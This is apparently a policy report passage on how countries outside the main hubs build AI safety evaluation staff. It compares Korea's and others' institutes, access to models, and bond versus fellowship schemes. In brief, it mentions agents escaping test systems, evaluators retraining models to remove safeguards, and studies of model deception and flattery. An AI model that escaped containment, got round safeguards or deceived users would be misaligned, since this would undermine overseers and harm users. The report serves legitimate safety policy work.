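South Korea opened its AI safety institute on 27 November 2024 inside ETRI, the state electronics and telecommunications research institute. At the time it had eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. It seems to have reached that size, since about 30 of its researchers attended a January 2026 workshop with US officials and national laboratories on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, according to Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야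 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026).

The lawmaker's figure of six presumably includes only people who carry out technical evaluations. If the British figure of 200 includes other staff, the comparison exaggerates the gap. But even with 30 staff to Britain's 200, South Korea would have less than a sixth as many.

The Korean institute has produced a lot for its size. Money Today reported that by August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 models from South Korea and abroad, including tests of their hacking ability. It has also assessed models in the government's Korean foundation model programme, and helped with checks before the National Assembly and the Korean internet company Kakao put AI systems into use. It has worked with Singapore to study whether AI agents leak data while doing routine tasks.

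South Korea's AI safety institute has published only some of its results, though the country's science ministry says this is still more than most countries have published. The ministry told Money Today that, apart from two joint British and American projects, the institute was the only one to have published an evaluation of a commercial model, Kakao's Kanana. This looks like an undercount, because the same article describes a British report on a simulated company network.

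South Korea's government plans to spend 27.4 billion won on AI safety and trust in 2027 and more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). The safety budget is less than half of one percent of the combined total, and it may also fund work outside the institute.

Spending on computing power is similarly unbalanced. The 2027 budget plan includes 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 next-generation Nvidia chips, mainly for building advanced models (서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). At that price, about 385 million won per chip, the entire safety and trust budget would buy about 70 chips.

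Kim has asked the government for a shared test facility with its own computers, cut off from outside networks. Korean companies could use it to test agents without the risk that one escapes into another system. He also wants private firms to take on specialised evaluations, because the institute cannot do all of them.

### Singapore, India and Kenya

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is a partnership in which a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, handles policy and international relations, and the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University leads the technical work. According to the institute's *About Us* page, the centre's funding is $50 million, presumably Singapore dollars, from October 2022. That grant predates the institute and also covers other work on digital trust, such as secure data sharing between companies, so it is not a budget for AI safety.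 The centre aims to train 100 researchers in digital trust.

The institute specialises in problems that evaluators in the main hubs might miss. It has tested AI systems across languages with other members of the network, translated local safety tests with Japan, and studied with Canada whether AI models that grade other models' answers do so consistently across languages. It also runs workshops and contests for countries in South-East Asia and the Pacific, so evaluators there can learn testing skills without moving abroad for a degree.

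India has organised its AI safety institute as a central body that works with universities, start-ups, companies and ministries, which do much of the research. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, wants the institute to develop approaches to AI safety that suit the developing world.

India's government invited proposals for AI safety projects in December 2024, received more than 400 and chose five, according to Press Information Bureau (2025). Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak or come from groups that do little safety research, but the response suggests that India has more people willing to work on AI safety than funded projects for them. A researcher who returned from Britain or the United States would compete for the same funding.

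India is also training more AI specialists. Lokmat Times reports that the programme is supporting more than 8,000 undergraduates, 500 PhD students and 5,000 other postgraduates. These students can work on any part of AI, and the figures don't show how many will choose safety.

Kenya is the only African member of the network. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it at the launch, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Membership gives Kenya a say in international guidance, but it is not evidence that the country has a team running tests.

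Most of the money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026). The government wants the country to become a net exporter of AI tools and is encouraging more basic research. For now, a Kenyan evaluator who came home might depend on foreign donors, as many of the HIV researchers trained through the Fogarty International Center did. Those donors could include AI companies whose products the evaluator tests, which would create a conflict of interest.

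### Staff and pay

Governments struggle to match what companies pay people with these skills. The best recent Korean evidence comes from a different government unit, which builds public AI services. In 2026 it advertised 26 expert posts and chose 11 people, but four withdrew, so it expected to fill seven (서 (2026), in *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*).

The usual salary ceiling was below 100 million won for 23 of the 26 posts. AI developers in South Korea with more than 12 years' experience earned about 106 million won on average in early 2025, and some at large companies earned around 200 million with bonuses. People in the industry blamed the pay, but experts may also have had doubts about joining a new unit whose budget the opposition wanted to abolish.

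Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK's institute has attracted top technical people despite paying less than the private sector. It can offer them early access to the most advanced models, which few employers besides the developers can do. The Korean institute cannot offer this, so it might have to pay more to attract the same people.

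Demand for evaluators is likely to grow. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If those rules take effect, private auditors will compete with public institutes for the same people but also give researchers more reasons to work outside the hubs.

Figures on scientists in general are a poor guide to how many AI researchers return home. For instance, the study that found nearly 10,000 scientists had moved back to China counted papers in selective journals, so it could have missed many AI researchers, who publish much of their work at conferences. It also cannot distinguish researchers who test models for dangerous abilities from those who build them.

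### What evaluators abroad can test

An evaluator in Nairobi or Seoul can examine open-weight models in more depth than closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Closed models stay on the developer's own computers.

| Type of model | Who can test it | What an evaluator can do | Main obstacle abroad |
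|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Anyone | Run it privately, retrain it, study its internal workings | Computing power |
| Closed, released | The developer's customers | Send it questions and build agents with it | The developer or its government can withdraw access |
| Unreleased | The developer and testers it selects | Whatever the developer agrees to | Getting any access at all |

Open-weight models are best for much safety research. An evaluator can retrain a model to remove its safeguards and see what a malicious user could make it do. A researcher can also trace what happens inside the model while it answers. Outsiders normally cannot do either with a closed model, which may refuse a dangerous question without showing whether it could have answered.

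However, results from open-weight models may not apply to the most advanced closed ones. Evaluation also comes after release, so an evaluator who finds a dangerous ability can warn people about it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The supply of open-weight models may also shrink. According to The Korea Times, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in July 2026 that the United States had moved from promoting open models towards closed systems, and that China could eventually do the same. He expected governments to try to tighten control of frontier models, which he compared to nuclear weapons.

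Released closed models are easier to access, but a foreign evaluator can lose that access suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). An evaluator halfway through a study of one of these models would have had to stop for almost three weeks. South Korea's AI Safety Institute discussed the controls in its forecasting report (Korea AISI, *다섯 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표*, 2026).

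Testing prevents the most harm when done before a model's release, because the developer can still fix a problem or delay the launch. Money Today found that South Korea's institute had never tested an unreleased model by August 2026, and the country had no legal channel for receiving one. The institute had earlier checked AI for Kakao and the National Assembly before they used it, but this did not involve access to a frontier model before its public release.

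Kim called access to unreleased models the institute's next big task. He said companies do not let evaluators in just because the evaluators want to test something, so South Korea would need diplomacy and new rules as well as better testing skills. Hiring more evaluators would not solve this problem, because even a Korean who had spent five years testing unreleased models in London would come home to an institute without access to such models.

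Reading another country's results is only a partial substitute. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they reached their findings but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons and successful ways around a model's safeguards. This is sensible because publishing such material could help attackers or let developers train models on the answers. But a government without access to it has to take some of the most important findings on trust.

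### Early access for the US government

The United States gave its own evaluators a more formal route to unreleased models in 2026. Lawfare reports that an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the system as licensing in practice, partly because of the export controls on Anthropic. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

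On 4 August, White House officials discussed the details of the proposal with executives from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. According to Money Today, it covered closed models that posed serious risks to national security, and would let government testers measure how well those models could carry out cyberattacks. The participants also discussed leaving out open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were already taking part in CAISI's pre-release tests.

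Receiving a model thirty days early is a large advantage. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 October and a thorough evaluation takes six weeks. American testers who receive it on 1 September can report most of their findings before the launch and finish by mid-October. A Korean team that has to wait for the release cannot finish until mid-November. By then the public will have been using the model for six weeks, and the developer may be preparing its next one.

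Much about the arrangement remains unclear. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not release details. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that CAISI also had no leader by then and was moving closer to the White House. Other governments therefore have little information for judging how independent CAISI's findings are.

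Britain has had access to unreleased models without this kind of framework, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its institute has used that access to find dozens of vulnerabilities. But the institute, which has the largest public team of evaluators, has no legal power to make developers share the models it was set up to test. It depends on their goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its access has been under threat.

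## Choosing a scheme for AI safety researchers

A government outside the leading hubs with money for ten AI safety researchers could fund ten doctorates abroad and require the graduates to return. It could send ten people abroad for a year and promise each of them a post when they return. It could also offer experienced researchers abroad a job at home and a research budget, or pay people who plan to stay abroad to work part-time.

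### What the seven cases support

A bond after a PhD is the scheme with the longest record, but there is little evidence that it leads to more research. Thailand's records and the Fulbright comparison suggest that most people with an obligation go home. But Chile's awards produced no clear gain in papers, and some returning scholars had little time for research. AI safety graduates could face a worse shortage of posts, since even South Korea's institute has only about 30 staff.

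The closest precedent for a short fellowship with a post at home is the African HIV programme, where most trainees took short courses or master's degrees and many came home to funded projects. The precedent applies only in part, because American scientists had a strong reason to keep working with HIV researchers in Uganda: they needed those researchers' patients for their studies. An AI evaluator in Kampala has less to offer a foreign laboratory, except perhaps tests in languages that nobody at the laboratory can judge.

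The Singaporean agency A*STAR has a fellowship of this kind. It pays early-career researchers for up to two years of postdoctoral training at foreign universities, research institutions or certain start-ups. They then work for three years at one of the agency's institutes, according to the scholarship website BrightSparks.

China's Young Thousand Talents programme is evidence for paying researchers to return. Its recruits gained most in fields where start-up money buys equipment, and AI safety is probably closer to chemistry than to pure mathematics in this respect, because experiments need computing power. But a small country can't copy China's large supply of students or its growing research budget, and it may have only two or three experienced safety researchers abroad to recruit.

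The Colombian data support visiting roles, but the foreign ties there seemed to depend on the go-between, so a government should expect to keep paying. AI companies may also forbid their staff to work for a foreign government, and the US government's suspicion of part-time posts in China could extend to posts in other countries. Researchers at universities and non-profits would be easier to hire.

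### Existing schemes that bind AI researchers

Several governments impose service obligations on people who study AI, though none of the schemes below is for AI safety alone. Turkey's is the closest to an ordinary bond. TÜBİTAK, the national research council, sets out the terms in *2213-A Yurt Dışı Doktora Burs Programı* (2026). The scheme covers doctorates in 13 fields, one of which is AI and data science, at foreign universities ranked in the top 100 for their subject.

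Turkish scholars get up to two years of funding for a doctorate that may take six. They must return within a month of finishing and work for as long as they were funded, at most two years. They can work in TÜBİTAK's institutes. If TÜBİTAK makes no offer within six months, they can propose a job in their field at a state university, a company with a recognised research or design centre, or a technology-park firm. These limits on where scholars can work are stricter than Indonesia's rule, which does not mention research.

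Scholars must provide guarantors or a bank guarantee before their funding starts. Those who break the terms repay everything in foreign currency, with interest. The currency requirement protects the government if the lira falls, but it makes the debt easiest to repay for people who earn dollars abroad and hardest for those who came home and then lost their jobs.

TÜBİTAK also limits trips abroad during service to a month, or six months with permission. Anyone who stays abroad longer owes money for the remaining service. A Turkish evaluator who wanted to spend a year with Britain's institute would have to finish her service first or pay.

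Kazakhstan's Bolashak scholarship requires graduates to return and work. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan’s Bolashak Scholarship Sends Over 12,000 Students Abroad in 30 Years* reports that 235 people, or 1.9% of graduates, have lost their awards for failing to return. About 31% of graduates work in government agencies, compared with 5% of Chile's foreign-trained doctoral scholars seven years after their awards. A bond can therefore help to staff a government, although some of the difference may be because most current Bolashak scholars are taking master's degrees. But in 2022 Aigul Zhumabayeva, a former member of parliament, complained that the country still had to hire foreign specialists after 29 years of the scheme.

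Bolashak added professional internships in AI in 2026. El.kz's *Kazakhstan to train nuclear energy and AI specialists abroad through Bolashak program* calls the category "Artificial Intelligence System Users", which suggests that interns will learn to use AI rather than test it. KGMU's *Applications open for the "Bolashak" and "Scientific internships" programs* (2026) reports that the scheme has 635 awards this year across all subjects.

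Two Singaporean doctoral scholarships require service from foreign students but not from citizens. AI Singapore (2026), the national AI programme, funds doctorates at Singaporean universities and includes safe and robust AI among its research themes. Foreign students receive up to S$6,300 a month and must then work for Singapore-based companies for two years. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt, including students who gain either status during the award. A*STAR's local doctoral scholarship requires three years' service from foreigners and none from citizens. An Indonesian who trained in Singapore could therefore owe service there when her own government wanted her back.

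The United States has a domestic version, run by the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF's *CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service (CyberAI SFS)* requires students to do AI or cybersecurity work for a government organisation for at least the length of their scholarship. The training covers securing AI systems and using AI to defend against hackers. NSF announced the first awards in July 2026. They went to 14 universities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

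CyberCorps, the older scheme that this one expands, shows that graduates may not get the jobs they were promised. From February 2025, agencies including NASA withdrew job offers to its students, according to Defense One (2025). Graduates who find no qualifying job within 18 months must repay the full scholarship, which can exceed $100,000. In November 2025, a government spokesperson said that nobody had yet had to repay and that officials planned to give graduates more time to find jobs, according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*. In 2026, the US cybersecurity agency cancelled its summer internships for these students (CyberMaterial's *CISA cancels CyberCorps summer internships*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has advised the government to make hiring more certain and to retain more of the scheme's recruits.

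### A worked example

The table compares the four options for ten people, using hypothetical figures. A work-year is one year of full-time safety research or evaluation for the home country, and its cost includes salary and computing. The table assumes that people who fail to return from a PhD or fellowship repay their training costs in full, without interest, and that none of the work would have happened without the scheme.

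| | Bond after a PhD | Short fellowship | Paid return | Visiting roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or start-up cost per person | $300,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | None |
| Yearly cost per person once working | $100,000 | $100,000 | $180,000 | $40,000 for a fifth of their time |
| People who do the work | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Years of work | 2032–2036 | 2028–2030 | 2028–2030 | 2027–2030 |
| Total work-years | 35 | 27 | 30 | 8 |
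| Total cost | $5.6 million | $3.6 million | $6.9 million | $1.6 million |
| Cost per work-year | $160,000 | $133,000 | $230,000 | $200,000 |

The short fellowship is the cheapest per work-year. The bond produces the most work, but none of it before 2032.

This ranking depends heavily on treating everyone's work as equally valuable. The bond is better value than the fellowship if a year of work by someone with a PhD is worth over 20% more than a year by someone with a one-year fellowship, which is a modest difference. For paid return to be better value than the fellowship, the difference has to be about 73%, which seems possible for someone who can set up a team and train its members, but unlikely for someone who works alone.

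When fewer people return under the bond and the rest repay, the government gets fewer work-years from evaluators, but the cost of each one doesn't change. If four people come home instead of seven and the other six repay, the government recovers everything it spent on those six, so the cost per work-year stays at $160,000. But it gets 20 work-years instead of 35.

Returnees who take jobs outside AI safety weaken the case for the bond more. Suppose two of the seven meet their obligation in such jobs. The government saves their salaries but has already paid for their doctorates, so the cost rises to $184,000 per work-year. A PhD graduate's work would then have to be worth 38% more than a fellow's to justify the bond.

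Visiting roles are the most sensitive to how much of the work would have happened anyway. A researcher in Toronto may already help former classmates unpaid. If half the work would have happened without the scheme, each extra work-year costs $400,000.

### Pay, distance and access to models

High pay makes a bond easy to buy out. A graduate who can save $100,000 a year more abroad than at home could repay the $300,000 in the example within three years, or an employer keen to hire her could pay it for her. The people with the best offers would probably leave first. Turkey's bond may be even easier to buy out because it covers only two years of funding. A government could set a much larger penalty, as some Thai contracts do, but that raises ethical objections and could deter good applicants.

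Distance hinders collaboration less in AI than in laboratory science. A researcher in Toronto can run the same open-weight model as a colleague in Nairobi, check her code and go through the test logs with her by video. This raises d, the contribution from abroad in the net-gain formula. Suppose a returnee would produce one unit of work a year at home and add 0.3 through colleagues. If she would have contributed 0.2 from abroad, each extra year at home adds a net 1.1 units. If remote work raises her contribution from abroad to 0.6, the gain falls to 0.7.

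Remote work also lets people who return keep working with colleagues abroad. The damage to their foreign ties may therefore be smaller than it was for the Fulbright fellows of the 1990s, at least for research on open-weight models.

Unreleased models are different, because a researcher loses access to them when she leaves the developer or government body that tests them. But she might not be much use to her home government on this subject while abroad, since she could hardly share confidential results. She can still bring home skill in designing tests. A government that wants the results could try to second one of its staff to a developer or to another government's institute.

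### Slow and fast schemes

The dates in the example are optimistic for the bond because they assume that ten people start their doctorates in January 2027. With time for applications and admissions, most of the service would fall in the mid-2030s. Whether that is too late depends on which forecast is used, and forecasts differ widely.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

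The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, which implies roughly a one-in-five chance overall by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

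Different definitions do not explain the gap. Lifland and colleagues use a stricter definition than the panel, requiring AI to beat top experts at virtually everything, but they expect such AI decades sooner.

The panel may have underestimated how fast AI is improving. It answered between 20 April and 11 May, and its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours.

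The November forecast is newer but relies heavily on a single METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues also say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Their group's forecast dates also change a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

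If the November forecast is right, the bond in the example produces its first evaluator more than four years after AI can replace AI researchers. Even a one-year fellowship may finish too late to help people prepare. Visiting roles could start within months, and so could paid return if the government recruited faster than the example assumes. If the panel is right, people under the bond will probably complete their service before AI can do most professional work, and the government has time to train them slowly.

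The bond is therefore good value only if the slower forecast is right, while a short fellowship can be good value under either. If there is a 50% chance that human safety research will still be worth paying for in 2032, and the government would stop funding posts if it were not, the bond's expected cost per useful work-year rises from $160,000 to $220,000. If the chance is below about 60%, the bond costs more per useful work-year than the visiting roles in the table, assuming that work before 2031 remains useful.

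Even if AI can do research, governments would still need human evaluators to explain results to ministers and take responsibility for decisions, but the skills they need may change. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and excessive flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

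AI models are worse than humans at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose one proposal from each of 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model matched experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

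For now, this favours people who can choose good questions and spot misleading results. Experienced researchers already have that judgment, which strengthens the case for paid return and visiting roles. A doctorate can also teach it, but slowly. One good researcher with many agents might do experiments that once needed a team, so it may also make sense to spend more of the budget on computing.

### The case for a bond, and against it

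Taxpayers may find a bond easier to accept than the alternatives. A minister can explain that the country paid for a student's doctorate and that the student will work there in return. It is harder to defend paying a researcher in California several times a local professor's salary to come home.

A bond can also supply a first group of researchers where none exist. A country with no experienced researchers abroad can't recruit returnees or visitors. If seven of its ten students came home at about the same time, they could form a team. They would also know the country's languages and institutions, which matters for evaluation. But most of this argument applies equally to a short fellowship, which would also recruit people at home.

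Many strong applicants in AI can get a funded doctoral place abroad with no obligation to their own government, so a bond may mostly attract people who can't. Participants' bad experiences can make this problem worse. Many CyberCorps students who spoke to CyberScoop said they regretted signing up, and future applicants will presumably hear about it.

People under a bond may also lose touch with the field. Turkey's travel limits would make it hard to work at a foreign institute during the years when an evaluator most needs contacts. Someone who spends those years in an unrelated job would fall behind quickly, because the models she studied would soon be out of date.

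For most governments with ten places, the short fellowship looks like the best starting point. They could give seven places to fellows and three to experienced researchers abroad, who could supervise the fellows part-time. A bond makes more sense where nobody is available to supervise fellows and the government is prepared to wait. The bond should be short, count only relevant work towards the obligation, and release graduates if no suitable post exists.

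### Records that would allow a fair test

NJIT's *Federal scholarships now available where AI and cybersecurity meet* reports that NSF judges colleges in its service scheme by how many students go on to government jobs. That measures compliance, and a government that wants to know whether it has gained research capacity should record much more:

- every applicant's score, including those who narrowly missed an award, and the reasons people gave for refusing one
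- the exact terms each person signed, and any later waiver or change
- where each person lives and works every year, for at least five years after the obligation ends
- how much of their time goes on safety research or evaluation
- what computing power they have, and whether they can test closed or unreleased models
- papers, tools and evaluations, with a note of any decision that used them
- local colleagues' work and foreign partners, with and without the funded researcher
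- all costs and repayments, including whether an employer paid the debt

The government should collect the same information from applicants who narrowly missed selection. Even with that comparison, ten people are far too few to show whether a scheme works, since one resignation would move the return rate by ten percentage points. Several countries could agree to keep the same records and pool their results.
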